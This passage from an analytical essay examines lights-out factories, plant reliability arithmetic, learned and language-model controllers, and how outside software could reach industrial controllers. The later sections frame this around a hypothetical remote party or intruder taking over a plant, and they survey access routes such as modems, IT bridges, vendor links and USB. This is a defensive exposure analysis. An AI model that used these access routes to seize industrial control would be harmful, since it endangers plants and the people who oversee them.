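Accounts differ on the dates. *Shining a Light on the Lack of Fully Automated "Dark Factories"*, by the American construction firm Gray, says the plant was operating "as far back as 2003" and, like Assembly, blames its closure on inflexible robots. The columnist Jim Pinto, in Automation World's *Fully automated factories approach reality* (2003), wrote as if the plant were still running, with a few engineers and technicians on site. The earlier date looks more likely. In 2002 an IBM manager, Steve Ward, told The Wall Street Journal that he and his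 colleagues had imagined factories without people in the 1980s, but had found that "to get the last person out cost a ton of money". IBM got more benefit from designing products that were easier to assemble.

Apple had a similar problem at its Macintosh factory in California, which opened in 1984. Assembly reports that electronic components kept getting smaller and the plant couldn't adjust. It closed in 1992. General Motors did better at its Vanguard axle plant in Michigan. In tests in 1987, the plant switched from one axle design to another in less than ten minutes, but it never became fully lights-out and also closed in 1992.

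A line can switch quickly between products its engineers planned for, but a part with an unplanned shape may need a new gripper or holder, which someone has to make and fit. Xiaomi's phone lines are modular, which has cut the time needed to convert one for a new model from a week to ten hours. That is fast for the industry, but a line that makes 600 phones an hour still loses 6,000 phones of output during the conversion.

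### What the Gartner forecast covered

Suppliers of factory software often cite a forecast from the research firm Gartner. iFactory's *Autonomous Factories*, for example, says that 60% of manufacturers "will adopt some form of lights-out manufacturing by 2026". The forecast appears to come from a Gartner report of February 2021. Dassault Systèmes' *Lights-Out Production will be a Reality by 2025*, a page that offers the report for download, says that 60% of manufacturers will have "more than two completely lights-out processes" by 2025.

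The later version is off by a year and leaves out the word "processes". Under the original wording, a company with three unattended machining cells would count even if thousands of people worked in the rest of its plants.

It is hard to say whether the forecast came true, because later surveys used different questions. AMT's 58% is close to the forecast, but job shops do the work that is easiest to leave unattended overnight. McKendrick (2024), in *Lights-Out Factories*, reports a National Association of Manufacturers survey in which 49% of executives expected to have fully or partly autonomous factories eventually. In another survey, reported by Supply Chain Management Review, 16% of respondents were very likely to implement lights-out manufacturing within two years. Gartner (2025) itself surveyed 128 manufacturing and supply chain leaders and found that two-thirds of organisations were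 not pursuing the redesign of operations that advanced automation requires. The forecast, which was not about factories without people, may have been about right for machine shops and too high for manufacturing as a whole.

### The jobs that remain

The jobs left to people in these plants are much the same as in the 1980s, although machines have since taken over parts of most of them. When a Kentucky factory gave its night shift to robots that decade, *Employees Exit but Work Goes On* in the Los Angeles Times reported that the machine-tool maker Mazak and another local company still employed people for intricate jobs and badly wanted technicians.

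Loading material is the most routine of the jobs that still need people. FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* describes a plant, consolidated in 2024, where an automatic warehouse feeds the machining cells and every step from the supply of materials to shipping is automated. Metal blanks are easier to load automatically because they are stiff and sit neatly in trays. At Xiaomi, people still load the tiny components. Gray cites American postal centres, where robots move 300,000 trays of mail a day but people drive the forklifts and swap full containers for empty ones.

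Jams are usually minor, such as a part lying crooked in a feeder, and a worker can often clear one in a minute by pulling the part out. Software can detect a jam and stop the machine, but it can clear the jam only with a device that can reach it and handle that particular problem.

Machines now do much of the tool changing. IMTS describes magazines that hold hundreds of cutting tools and systems that check tools for wear and call up replacements. FANUC's motor-parts plant has also automated the supply of cutting fluid and the exchange of chuck jaws, the clamps that hold a part in a lathe. Switching products is harder to automate. Makuta Micro Molding, which makes millions of tiny plastic parts a month, needs people only to set up the machines for each run. Setup is very little work for a company with long runs, but a company that changes products every day would need someone there every day.

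Flexible parts, like the wiring and carpets that people still fit in cars, are hard for robots to handle because they change shape when gripped. Process plants mostly avoid the problem. Sodhi told Assembly that their production runs are longer, material handling is simpler, and valves are easy to open and close automatically.

Repair is still largely manual. Sensors can show that a bearing is wearing out, and software can schedule the replacement, but a technician has to remove the old bearing and fit the new one. Most of what companies call automated maintenance covers single, predictable chores such as cleaning a die. FANUC improved the ventilation of its new motor-parts plant until the air was as safe as in an ordinary assembly factory, which suggests that people still have to go in.

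Calibration is more automated. A probe on a machine tool can measure each part, and the controller can correct for drift. At FANUC's moulding-machine plant, the factory server sends settings to each finished machine and stores its test results. But a probe can drift too, so someone has to check it against a reference of known size. Someone also has to realign the machine after a collision.

People also still have to judge unexpected defects, such as an odd smell or a new kind of scratch, and decide whether they matter and where they came from. Cameras are good at finding flaws like those they were trained on, and Xiaomi says that its AI finds defects in car castings with nearly 100% accuracy. In the survey that Supply Chain Management Review reported, undetected quality problems were the second-biggest obstacle to lights-out manufacturing, after cost. On a line that makes 600 phones an hour,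 a fault that goes unnoticed for an eight-hour night can spoil 4,800 phones.

### Why a long line stops so often

Suppose a line has 50 stations in a row, with no room for parts to wait between them, and each station stops once in 200 hours. That is a decent record for a single station, about one stop every eight days. But a stop at any station halts the whole line, so the rates add up:

stops per hour = 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25

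The line stops every four hours on average, or 180 times in a 30-day run of 720 hours. To average one stop per run, each of the 50 stations would have to go 50 × 720 = 36,000 hours between stops, or more than four years. Even then, the chance of a month with no stops would be only 37%. For a 90% chance, each station would need about 340,000 hours between stops, or 39 years.

The calculation assumes that stations stop independently and at a steady rate, which is only approximately true. Worn tools fail more often than new ones, and a power dip or a bad batch of parts can stop several stations together. Whether stops coincide affects the line's availability, the share of time it is able to work. A line of twenty unbuffered stations, each available 99% of the time, is available about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰) if their stops are independent, 80% if no two stations are ever down at once, and 99%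 if all twenty always go down together.

How much production a stop costs depends mainly on how soon someone can deal with it. For the 50-station line, which runs for four hours between stops:

| Who clears the stop | Time lost per stop | Share of time the line runs |
|---|---|---|
| A worker beside the line | 3 minutes | 99% |
| A technician called in from home | 2 hours | 67% |
| The next shift | 8 hours | 33% |

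The machines are equally reliable in all three rows. A remote party operating this line without its staff would get about four hours of production, on average, before someone had to intervene on site.

Stoppages are much less of a problem for a small workshop. By the same arithmetic, one moulding machine that stops every 200 hours has a 96% chance of running through an eight-hour night, compared with 14% for the 50-station line. If one of ABA-PGT's fourteen machines stopped, the other thirteen could carry on, because none of them needed its gears.

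Engineers have two main ways to reduce lost output on a long line. The first is to add buffers, which are stores of half-finished parts between stations. While a station is down, those after it use up the stored parts and those before it fill the empty places. One very large buffer in the middle of the 20-station line would raise its output from 82% to about 90% of the maximum, and very large buffers between all the stations would raise it to nearly 99%. But a buffer covers a stop only while it has parts or space left, and someone still has to clear the stop. Ten minutes' worth of parts will cover a three-minute jam, but not a failure at midnight that nobody fixes until six.

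The second is self-recovery, which reduces the number of stops that need a person. For example, a robot might drop a badly gripped part and pick up another. If every station on the 50-station line could clear 90% of its own stops, the line would need someone every 40 hours, or 18 times in 30 days. To need someone only once in 30 days, the stations would have to clear 99.4% of their stops.

FANUC has been automating the factory that makes cabinets for its robot controllers for more than two decades. According to FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS*, the first building, which opened in 2000, automated cutting, bending, welding and painting but had clumsy parts handling and minor stoppages. The second, in 2011, added buffers to cut waiting time and robot vision to improve reliability. The third, in 2016, added inspections of bends and welds. FANUC began renewing the first building in 2022,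 adding wireless devices, to avoid trouble with cables, and equipment that cleans the dies. FANUC does not report how often production stopped, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Its stated goal for the renewed building is to run compact equipment for long hours "with minimal staff".

### Robots on the remaining jobs in 2025 and 2026

Collaborative robots, which are meant to work with people, made up nearly a quarter of the robots ordered in North America in the second quarter of 2025, according to Alex Shikany of the Association for Advancing Automation, an industry group. He told Manufacturing Dive that he did not expect a wholesale shift to dark factories within five years.

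The most specific figures on replacing people come from Xiaomi, which has been testing humanoid robots in its car plant. TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026) reports on the first trial, in which two robots worked for three hours. Their main task was to load self-tapping nuts at an assembly station. eWeek's *Xiaomi's New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial* gives the success rate as 90.2% at the plant's normal pace of one cycle every 76 seconds. Four months later the success rate had reached 98%, one percentage point below that of human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). Xiaomi also reported 90% on two new tasks, folding parts bins for reuse and sorting the side panels of centre consoles. The panels are flexible, and handling flexible parts is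 one of the harder jobs to automate.

With one attempt per cycle, a 90.2% success rate means a failure about every 13 minutes. At 98%, the robot would fail about every hour, and at the human rate of 99%, about every two hours. This is fast progress for four months, but Humanoid Guide points out that Xiaomi published the 98% figure without the cycle time, the uptime, the degree of autonomy or the number of parts. The first trial had time for about 140 cycles at that pace. If the 98% came from a sample that small, the robot would have failed about three times and a human worker once or twice, so the difference between 98% and 99% could easily be chance.

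The rates also don't measure what happens after a failure. A worker who drops a nut usually picks it up and tries again. If the robot can do the same, a 98% success rate may be good enough for routine production, but if a person has to step in after each failure, the station still needs an attendant. Loading nuts, sorting panels and folding bins are also repetitive tasks in a fixed place. A robot that cleared jams or repaired other machines would face a different problem each time, and a clumsy attempt could extend a three-minute stop to three hours.

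## Remote and AI control that plants already allow

People have to be on the factory floor to clear jams and change bearings, but they can set temperatures and speeds from elsewhere. Plant owners have been moving that work to distant control rooms for years, and more recently have given parts of it to software that learns. Their experience is the best evidence on whether people or software can run a line to specification remotely.

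### Control rooms, supplier links and PLCs on servers

The mining company Rio Tinto runs its iron-ore mines in Western Australia from an operations centre in Perth, about 1,500 km away. Air Liquide, which makes industrial gases, opened a centre near Lyon in 2017 to control production at 22 French sites. Aker BP has controlled its Ivar Aasen oil platform in the North Sea from a room in Trondheim since 2019, though a crew still works on board.

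Gas plants suit this arrangement better than bottling plants do. An air separation plant cools air until it liquefies, then distils it into oxygen and nitrogen. The raw material needs no loading, and much of the product leaves by pipe. Technicians can look after several sites and drive to whichever needs repair.

The remote operators mostly change set points, start and stop equipment, and respond to alarms. The feedback loops stay on site, usually in a distributed control system (DCS), which links many controllers so that a few operators can run a whole process plant. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the automation company ABB, describes large systems with dozens of controllers and hundreds of thousands of sensors and actuators. If the link to the control room fails, the local controllers can hold their last set points or shut the plant down in an orderly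 way. Short delays in the link hardly matter, because a column that takes an hour to settle is not affected by a set point arriving half a second late.

Owners therefore already run some production to specification from far away. Their operators have accurate drawings, years of data and colleagues on site they can phone, which an intruder would not get from a stolen password.

Machine suppliers can reach less of the plant than operators in a remote control room, but they can sometimes change more on the machines they do reach. The maker of a packaging machine may connect over an encrypted link, read the fault log and change the PLC program, which those operators normally can't change. Many plants open the link only on request and have an employee stand by the machine, since a remote technician can't see whether someone has a hand in it. The supplier usually knows little about the plant's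 recipes and orders or the equipment on either side of the machine.

The PLC itself can also be replaced by a virtual PLC, which runs the control program and its scan cycle as software on an ordinary server connected to the sensors and valves over a network. Siemens sells a virtual version of its S7-1500 controller, and Audi has used virtual PLCs on local servers at its Neckarsulm site. The servers are local because distance adds delay. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre per millisecond, so a signal to a data centre 1,000 km away and back takes at least 10 milliseconds, which is a whole cycle for a fast PLC. A slow process could tolerate the delay, but it would then depend on the long link for every valve movement rather than just for new set points.

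A virtual PLC also lets anyone who administers its server pause, copy or replace the controller without going near the machine, so managing the controller falls partly to people with business IT skills.

### Model predictive control

Most feedback loops in process plants use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. The controller adds three corrections, based on the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. It uses one measurement to adjust one valve, so it cannot balance competing goals.

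Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the process to predict the effects of possible sequences of adjustments. It selects the best sequence, makes the first adjustment, then measures the process and repeats the calculation. Refineries have used it since the late 1970s.

Suppose a heater has to bring syrup from 60 degrees to a set point of 65. In this simplified model, the temperature rises each minute by whatever amount of heating the controller applies, measured in degrees. The controller looks two minutes ahead and chooses two amounts, *u*₁ and *u*₂, that make this cost as small as possible:

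cost = (gap after minute 1)² + (gap after minute 2)² + *u*₁² + *u*₂²

The gaps are distances from the set point, and the last two terms penalise heavy use of steam.

| Plan | *u*₁ and *u*₂ | Temperatures | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heating | 0 and 0 | 60, 60 | 25 + 25 + 0 + 0 = 50 |
| All at once | 5 and 0 | 65, 65 | 0 + 0 + 25 + 0 = 25 |
| Evenly | 2 and 2 | 62, 64 | 9 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 18 |
| Best plan | 3 and 1 | 63, 64 | 4 + 1 + 9 + 1 = 15 |

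Software calculates the best plan directly, without trying out alternatives. Setting the two derivatives of the cost to zero gives *u*₁ as three-fifths of the starting gap and *u*₂ as one-fifth. The plan stops a degree short of the set point because this cost penalizes a degree of heating as much as a degree of error. Engineers adjust that weighting to suit the plant.

The controller applies only the first move, 3 degrees. If a batch of cold syrup then arrives and the thermometer reads 62 degrees instead of 63, the gap to the target is 3 degrees, so the controller drops the old second move of 1 degree and calculates a new pair, 1.8 and 0.6 degrees. The same calculation includes limits. If the steam valve can add no more than 2.5 degrees a minute, the best plan from 60 degrees becomes 2.5 and then 1.25 degrees, with a total penalty of about 15.6.

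In a real plant the model may cover dozens of temperatures, flows and valves. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, describes the usual arrangement, called advanced process control (APC). The predictive software sends set points to the PID loops in real time. This reduces deviations, so the plant can run closer to its limits. The method works less well with rapid vaporisation, large changes in raw material or changes to the machinery, because the model then no longer fits the plant.

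In many large plants, software already picks the set points minute by minute, without an operator approving each one. Operators set the software's goals and limits and can switch it off.

### Learned controllers in chemical and gas plants

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually learns to choose actions that score well. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed such a method for plant control in 2018. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, they tested it at a plant of the chemical company JSR in Yokkaichi, Japan, in what Yokogawa called a world first.

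The equipment was a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible, and rain or snow could upset the balance. Neither PID nor APC had solved the problem.

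The team trained the controller on a simulator instead of the real column, then checked its choices against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. For the next six months the software only gave recommendations, and operators typed in the ones they accepted. Finally, it took over the two valves, within fixed limits. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the plant's present owner, ENEOS Materials, said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop the software at any time.

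The controller ran for 840 hours without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, it replaced about 3,360 rounds of manual valve adjustments. The software controlled two valves on one column, although the announcement's headline describes AI as controlling "a chemical plant".

Yokogawa (2023) announced the controller's formal adoption after almost a year of testing, during which the outside temperature varied by about 40°C and the same model kept working after maintenance changed parts of the plant. Yokogawa reports that the controller used 40% less steam to hold the liquid level than manual control did, though the saving for the whole plant is smaller. According to Control Global, by 2026 the controller had been in routine production for more than four years without problems related to the model. Yokogawa sponsored that report, but the plant's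 decision to keep using the controller for so long is good evidence that it works.

Later projects have expanded the role of learned controllers. Yokogawa (2025) describes several of them working together at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas with a solvent called amine. The companies introduced them in three phases, again after training on a simulator. Early results show that the unit uses 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, with fewer manual interventions. The companies were still evaluating the project when they published these figures.

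On 19 November 2026 Yokogawa made the method a standard function of CENTUM, its main control system. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a summary that AI agents wrote from a French trade report, explains that the learned model runs inside the station that runs the ordinary control loops. Operators follow it on their usual screens, much as they would a PID loop. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, but that number is weak evidence of how many plants will train a controller and switch the function on.

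Other suppliers make broader claims. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) announces a system for the petrochemical company Borouge International. PR Newswire's *中控技术TPT获人民日报报道 赋能京博石化迈向AI驱动自主运行* (2026), a release about the Chinese supplier SUPCON, describes Jingbo Petrochemical as moving towards AI-driven autonomous operation with a large model trained on time series. Evonik says AI helps its Oxeno business save energy.

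Phrases like "helps save energy" and "autonomous operation" can describe very different amounts of control. In its 2022 announcement, Yokogawa distinguished between software that moves valves directly, software that enters set points for existing loops, and software that suggests set points to a person. "Helps save energy" would fit all three, and "autonomous operation" could mean that a control room has no operators or that its operators approve fewer decisions.

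The Yokkaichi project also gives an idea of how much preparation a learned controller needs. Preparing one for two valves took 18 months, a simulator of the plant, past data and the judgement of experienced operators. Later projects can reuse the method, but training a controller on one distillation column does not prepare it for another, even one next door. An outsider would find it hard to build such a controller without the plant's data.

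### Language model agents on test equipment

Language models need less preparation for each new task, because they can read a manual, a list of sensors or a request in plain words. An agent combines a model with software tools, so the model's output can trigger an action such as starting a conveyor. Researchers have tried agents in roles from planning production to writing PLC programs.

*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Stuttgart, describes how language models controlled a small modular production line in a laboratory. A digital twin, a software copy synchronized with the line, gave the models text descriptions of what each module was doing and could do. One model broke a user's request into steps for the modules, and others turned each step into commands for transport robots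 and arms. The line successfully carried out the plans for 88% of 50 plain-language requests.

A second test measured single decisions. The agents read a series of events from the line and produced a command, which counted as correct if it matched a reference answer. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was right in 81 of 100 cases. It got every routine case right but only 41% of the exceptions, such as missing parts and failed sensors, which implies that about 32 of the cases were exceptions. In one example, a conveyor failed to move forward and the correct response was to alert a supervisor. The generated command instead ran the conveyor backwards for two seconds to clear a possible jam. A person might have tried the same thing, but a broken part could have stopped the conveyor.

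After further training on examples from the line, GPT-4o got all 100 cases right. This is a large improvement, but only about 32 of the cases were exceptions, so the result is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 9% on exceptions. Xia recommends such training only where engineers can describe the range of situations the system will meet, but exceptions are often situations that nobody has described. People monitored the experiments throughout and could intervene.

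*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes a framework that adds a checking step. One agent proposes a move, a simulation tests it, and another agent checks whether it breaks any limits. A failed proposal goes back for another attempt. If none of the attempts produces a valid move, a cautious fallback program or a person takes control.

Its first test used 180 randomly generated diagrams of states and permitted transitions instead of a plant. In each diagram, the models had to find a route from a fault to normal operation. GPT-4o and a smaller version of it found a valid route every time within five retries. An ordinary search algorithm would also find one every time, almost instantly, so the result is better evidence for the value of the checking step than for any need for a language model.

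The second test used real equipment. The controller had to keep two small electric heaters at a set average temperature while a fan cooled one of them. GPT-3.5, an older model, had an average error of 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for a PID controller. On a simulated copy, the errors were 0.62 and 0.21 degrees. The paper calls the performance similar, but the language model's error was about a third larger on the real heaters and about three times as large in the simulation. In one calculation, a model overestimated the temperature 30 seconds ahead by more than three degrees.

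Spec2Control uses language models at an earlier stage, to write the control logic. It takes a control narrative, a document in which process engineers describe in prose how a plant should behave, and produces a diagram of connected standard blocks, such as sensors, PID controllers and valves. Koziolek and colleagues tested it with GPT-5 on 65 sections from ten artificial narratives modelled on real plants. It made 98.6% of the main control connections correctly and set 168 of 173 alarm values correctly. The team compared the diagrams with expert-reviewed versions, but did not run the generated diagrams on a simulated or real process.

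The paper also reports a saving of 94% to 96% in labour, which leaves out the time an engineer needs to check whether the logic is right. The median estimate for that is 43 minutes per section, and diagrams drawn by hand need the same check. Including it on both sides changes the result:

| Time per section | By hand | With Spec2Control |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the diagram | 86 to 128 minutes | none |
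| Fix obvious errors | included above | 5 minutes |
| Check the logic | 43 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Total | 129 to 171 minutes | 48 minutes |

The saving is then 63% to 72%, which would still be valuable on a project that can occupy ten engineers for more than a year. In spot tests on commercial projects, including a desalination plant and an asphalt works, Spec2Control's output was of similar quality for self-contained sections. But it did not yet write start-up and shutdown sequences, which a remote party would need to run a plant from a standstill.

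*From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, October 2026) describes an agent whose PLC code runs a demonstration plant. The plant pushes chrome, red and black metal discs onto a conveyor, puts inserts into some of them, and sorts them into boxes. The agent has four levels of access: giving advice, writing code, compiling it, and loading it onto the PLC. The engineer starts the last two steps and has to confirm the loading explicitly.

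In the published example, the engineer asks for a new sequence of discs, compiles the code and loads it, and the machine produces the sequence. When asked for blue discs, the agent replies that the plant has no magazine, sensor or sorting path for them. The agent could have the machine produce new combinations, but they all used parts the machine was built to handle.

The researchers also had to tell the model how the machine was laid out, including where the magazines were and which way the belt moved, because the list of signals did not include this. They have not yet measured a success rate.

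| System | Task | Equipment | Success | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuttgart agents | Plan and command production | Real laboratory line | 88% of 50 requests; 81% of 100 commands, 100% after training | Monitor and intervene |
| 2025 framework | Plan recovery from faults; control temperature | Abstract diagrams; two small heaters, real and simulated | 100% valid routes; larger errors than PID | Take over if no valid move emerges |
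| Spec2Control | Write control logic | None in the main test | 98.6% of main connections | Check, correct and test |
| Plant-aware agent | Write and load PLC code | Real demonstration machine | Not yet measured | Start compilation and confirm loading |

Most of these results come from models at least one generation old, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes. But better models would still need a description of the plant, and someone would still have to test their output on the equipment.

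### How many agents have reached production

The survey *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, May 2026) screened 2,341 publications and kept 88 that described a concrete agent system. It graded each by technology readiness level, a scale from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in operation).

| Readiness level | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3, research | 14 | 16% |
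| 4 to 6, laboratory tests to demonstrations | 66 | 75% |
| 7 to 9, system prototypes to operational use | 8 | 9% |

At most eight of the systems had therefore reached production, and probably fewer, since the top band includes prototypes. Only 19 of the 88 concerned production and manufacturing control. Many of the others had nothing to do with factories and covered areas such as power grids, computer networks and product design.

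The survey also recorded the agents' purposes, which included helping users in 71 systems and control in 23. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the models as extending control engineers' abilities rather than replacing the engineers. Official guidance on AI in OT also favours keeping people in the loop.

The true number in production at the end of 2026 is probably higher than eight. The literature search ended in September 2025, so it misses more than a year of fast progress, and companies that run agents in their plants have little reason to write papers about them. Still, there is no well-documented case of a language model running a full-scale production line on its own, whereas learned controllers have a four-year record in a chemical plant.

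### Why language models set goals and fast controllers act

Speed is one reason for the difference. A PLC with a 10-millisecond cycle completes 200 cycles in the two seconds a language model might take to reply. The table compares several response times with that cycle and with the fast milk line described earlier, which handles 850 bottles a minute.

| Response | Time | PLC cycles | Bottles passed |
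|---|---|---|---|
| One PLC cycle | 10 milliseconds | 1 | 0.14 |
| A quick reply from a language model | 2 seconds | 200 | 28 |
| Average decision in the 2025 framework, simulated heaters | 12 seconds | 1,200 | 170 |
| Average decision in the 2025 framework, real heaters | 34 seconds | 3,400 | 480 |

The decisions on the heaters took so long partly because the agents checked and revised their own proposals. The temperature also kept changing while they worked, so their information went out of date and they needed more attempts. Decisions on the real heaters took between 11 and 73 seconds. A controller has to meet its deadline every time, so the slowest decision matters more than the average.

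Engineers get around this by dividing the work as on the bottling line. The language model chooses a goal, such as a product, a sequence or a set point, and the PLC controls the equipment to reach it. An intruder's model would have the same limit and would have to rely on the plant's own controllers for the fast work.

Some processes are slow enough for a language model to control directly. As a rule of thumb, a controller should be able to act about ten times while a process responds. A model that replies in two seconds could therefore handle processes that take 20 seconds or more to respond, and one that takes 34 seconds could handle those that take nearly six minutes or more. Large heated tanks, kilns, fermenters, wastewater basins and many distillation columns can be that slow. Either model would be fast enough for Yokkaichi, where operators made an adjustment every 15 minutes, but it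 would also need good judgement.

The delay is also specific to large models. A learned controller like Yokogawa's is small enough to run inside the plant's control system. Koziolek and colleagues give typical cycles of 100 to 1,000 milliseconds for process controllers. These are 10 to 100 times as long as the cycle of the PLC in the table, which leaves more time for the calculation.

A program written by a language model has no such delay once it is on the controller. GPT-5 took about an hour to process a complete control narrative for Spec2Control, but after an engineer tests and loads the resulting logic, the controller executes it as fast as any other program and no longer needs the model. If one of the five wrong alarm values had reached a plant, the controller would have applied that too, in every cycle, until someone noticed.

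## Whether software outside a plant can reach its controllers

The owners of those plants and laboratories gave the software access. An outsider has to find an existing connection, so defenders judge a plant's exposure by tracing its connections. For each one, they need to know who can use it, what equipment it leads to, whether it carries commands or only readings, and whether anyone would notice misuse.

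Checking whether outside software can reach a plant's controllers takes a list of the plant's equipment, which many companies don't have. *Visibility Key to Reducing Security Risk* (gHale, 2026) reports a Honeywell survey of more than 600 industrial security leaders, in which 88% called their operational technology (OT) security programme mature but only 21% had a complete inventory of their OT equipment. At least 67% therefore called a programme mature without knowing everything it had to protect. Honeywell sells OT security products and gains from publicising such gaps, but *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a similar result from another survey, in which 68% of critical infrastructure leaders could not see every connected device.

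### Four routes to a controller

The most direct route is a PLC that anyone on the internet can contact. The connection is often through a cellular modem, which a contractor or machine supplier installs so that technicians can check the equipment without a visit. The modem bypasses the company's own network, so it may be missing from the inventory and from routine scans. *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (Cheek, 2026) discusses 4,131 internet addresses that responded as equipment from Rockwell Automation, an American maker of PLCs. About 1,500 of them were running modem software, with the PLC connected behind the modem, so securing only the PLC would leave the modem open.

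A second route runs from business IT, usually through a server or an engineer's computer connected to both the business and plant networks. An intruder who has taken over an office account can look for that machine. Dragos' *Launched* (2026), a summary of the OT security company's yearly report, says that 73% of all the incidents the company has ever responded to involved stolen credentials for an encrypted remote link or for a jump host, a computer that staff log in to first to reach OT. The figure covers only incidents in which companies called Dragos for help, so it doesn't measure how often plants are broken into.

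Suppliers and maintenance firms often have their own remote access to plants. SANS's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* (2026) describes engineering firms and equipment vendors as targets because a single firm may have access to dozens of plants. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), a yearly survey by SANS, which sells security training, reports that 22% of its 330 respondents had an OT security incident in the past year, and that half of those incidents involved unauthorised access from outside. That is about 36 organisations, too few for a precise estimate. According to Dragos's summary of the same survey (2025), 31% of respondents had no central list of the points where someone could connect remotely.

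Malicious software can reach even equipment with no network connection if someone carries it in on a USB stick or a technician's laptop that was infected elsewhere. *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* (Capra, Forbes and colleagues, 2026) attributes 60% of the incidents of unknown origin at one global manufacturer to USB devices that insiders brought in. The paper was written for Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells security services. On a truly isolated network, this software can't receive new instructions or send back readings, so its author has to decide in advance what it will do.

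### Are industrial systems isolated?

Physical separation, which engineers call an air gap, used to protect control systems. Some plants still have an air gap, but industrial control systems are no longer generally isolated.

*Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) reports an analysis by the security company Forescout, which found that OT devices often shared a network segment with other company equipment. An intruder who controls an office printer on the same segment as a PLC can reach the PLC without crossing another network boundary, even if the PLC isn't on the internet. Dragos found poor segmentation between business IT and OT in 81% of its assessments. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) cites a survey by Fortinet, another security company, in which the share of businesses with remote access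 to OT rose from 40% in 2022 to 54% in 2024.

All three companies sell products that find or close such gaps, and their customers are not a random sample of factories, so the percentages could be well off. But even if the true share of plants with poor segmentation were half what Dragos found, it would still be about two in five.

A good test for a particular plant is to ask how production figures leave the building. If a manager can see today's output on a phone, data has a path out, and the defender has to find out whether anything can come in by the same path.

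### Counting controllers on the internet

Scanning companies regularly try to contact every IPv4 address, the older and still most common kind of internet address, and record what answers. A crude count of exposed control systems looks for open ports (the numbered channels on which programs listen) that industrial protocols customarily use, but many unrelated programs use the same ports. A stricter count includes only addresses that complete an exchange in the industrial protocol itself. *All that Glitters is not Gold* (Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis, 2025) found that the crude method returned about 23 times as many addresses as the strict one. At that ratio, a reported three million exposed control systems could really be about 130,000.

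The table also includes counts from *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) and *Automated Detection of ICS Honeypots* (Malnati, 2026). Umbelino works for Bitsight, which sells security ratings and monitoring. Malnati's work is a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology.

| Count | Period | Exposed addresses | Protocols covered | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodda and Mavroudis | Published 2025 | 68,243 | 15 | Some labelled, but included |
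| Mladenov and colleagues | April 2024 | About 140,000 | 17 | 15% |
| Mladenov and colleagues | January 2025 | About 150,000 | 17 | 25% |
| Umbelino | Monthly, 2025 | About 180,000 | 15 | Known ones removed |
| Malnati | Published 2026 | About 143,000 | 28 | About a quarter of active addresses |

The decoys, or honeypots, are computers that imitate industrial equipment so that researchers can study whoever contacts them. Counting them can make a decline look like growth. Mladenov and colleagues found about 10,000 more addresses in January 2025 than in April 2024, but after they removed the suspected decoys, the number of apparently real systems fell from about 120,000 to about 112,000. Some decoys pass as real, so even 112,000 may be too high.

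The totals also overstate the number of sites, because one site can have several addresses. Cheek grouped 434 American addresses that responded as Rockwell equipment into 285 clusters, the largest with 19 neighbouring addresses. The scanning company Censys found 2,945 such addresses in the United States in July 2026, which at the same ratio would represent about 1,900 sites. This estimate is rough because the sample wasn't random and neighbouring addresses can belong to different owners. Cheek's employer, Flare, sells exposure monitoring, but his correction makes the problem look smaller.

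A single scan can also miss devices. In Flare's data, a snapshot found 1,512 Rockwell controllers in the United States, while a month of scanning found 2,810. Changing addresses explained almost none of the difference, since only 28 of 2,623 identifiable devices appeared at more than one address. The rest of the difference apparently came from devices going offline and coming back. A defender who scans once and finds nothing may therefore have missed a controller whose modem was off at the time.

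Many of the real devices have little to do with factories. In the April 2024 count, up to 27% used two protocols common in heating, lighting and other building systems, and about 5% were fuel tank gauges. A reply from an address also gives little information about what the device controls or whether it would accept a stranger's command.

Nobody knows how many controllers exist, so these counts can't show what share is exposed. It is probably small. The world's factories have about 5 million robots, each with its own controller, and 112,000 is about 2% of that number. Including PLCs in the total would make the percentage even lower.

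The total number of exposed addresses isn't changing much. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) gives about 134,000 in early 2026, up 4% from 2024, and new decoys could account for an increase that small. Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* (2026) reports that the exposure of four types of product that Iranian attackers had previously targeted or shown interest in fell by 3% to 31% from June 2025 to March 2026.

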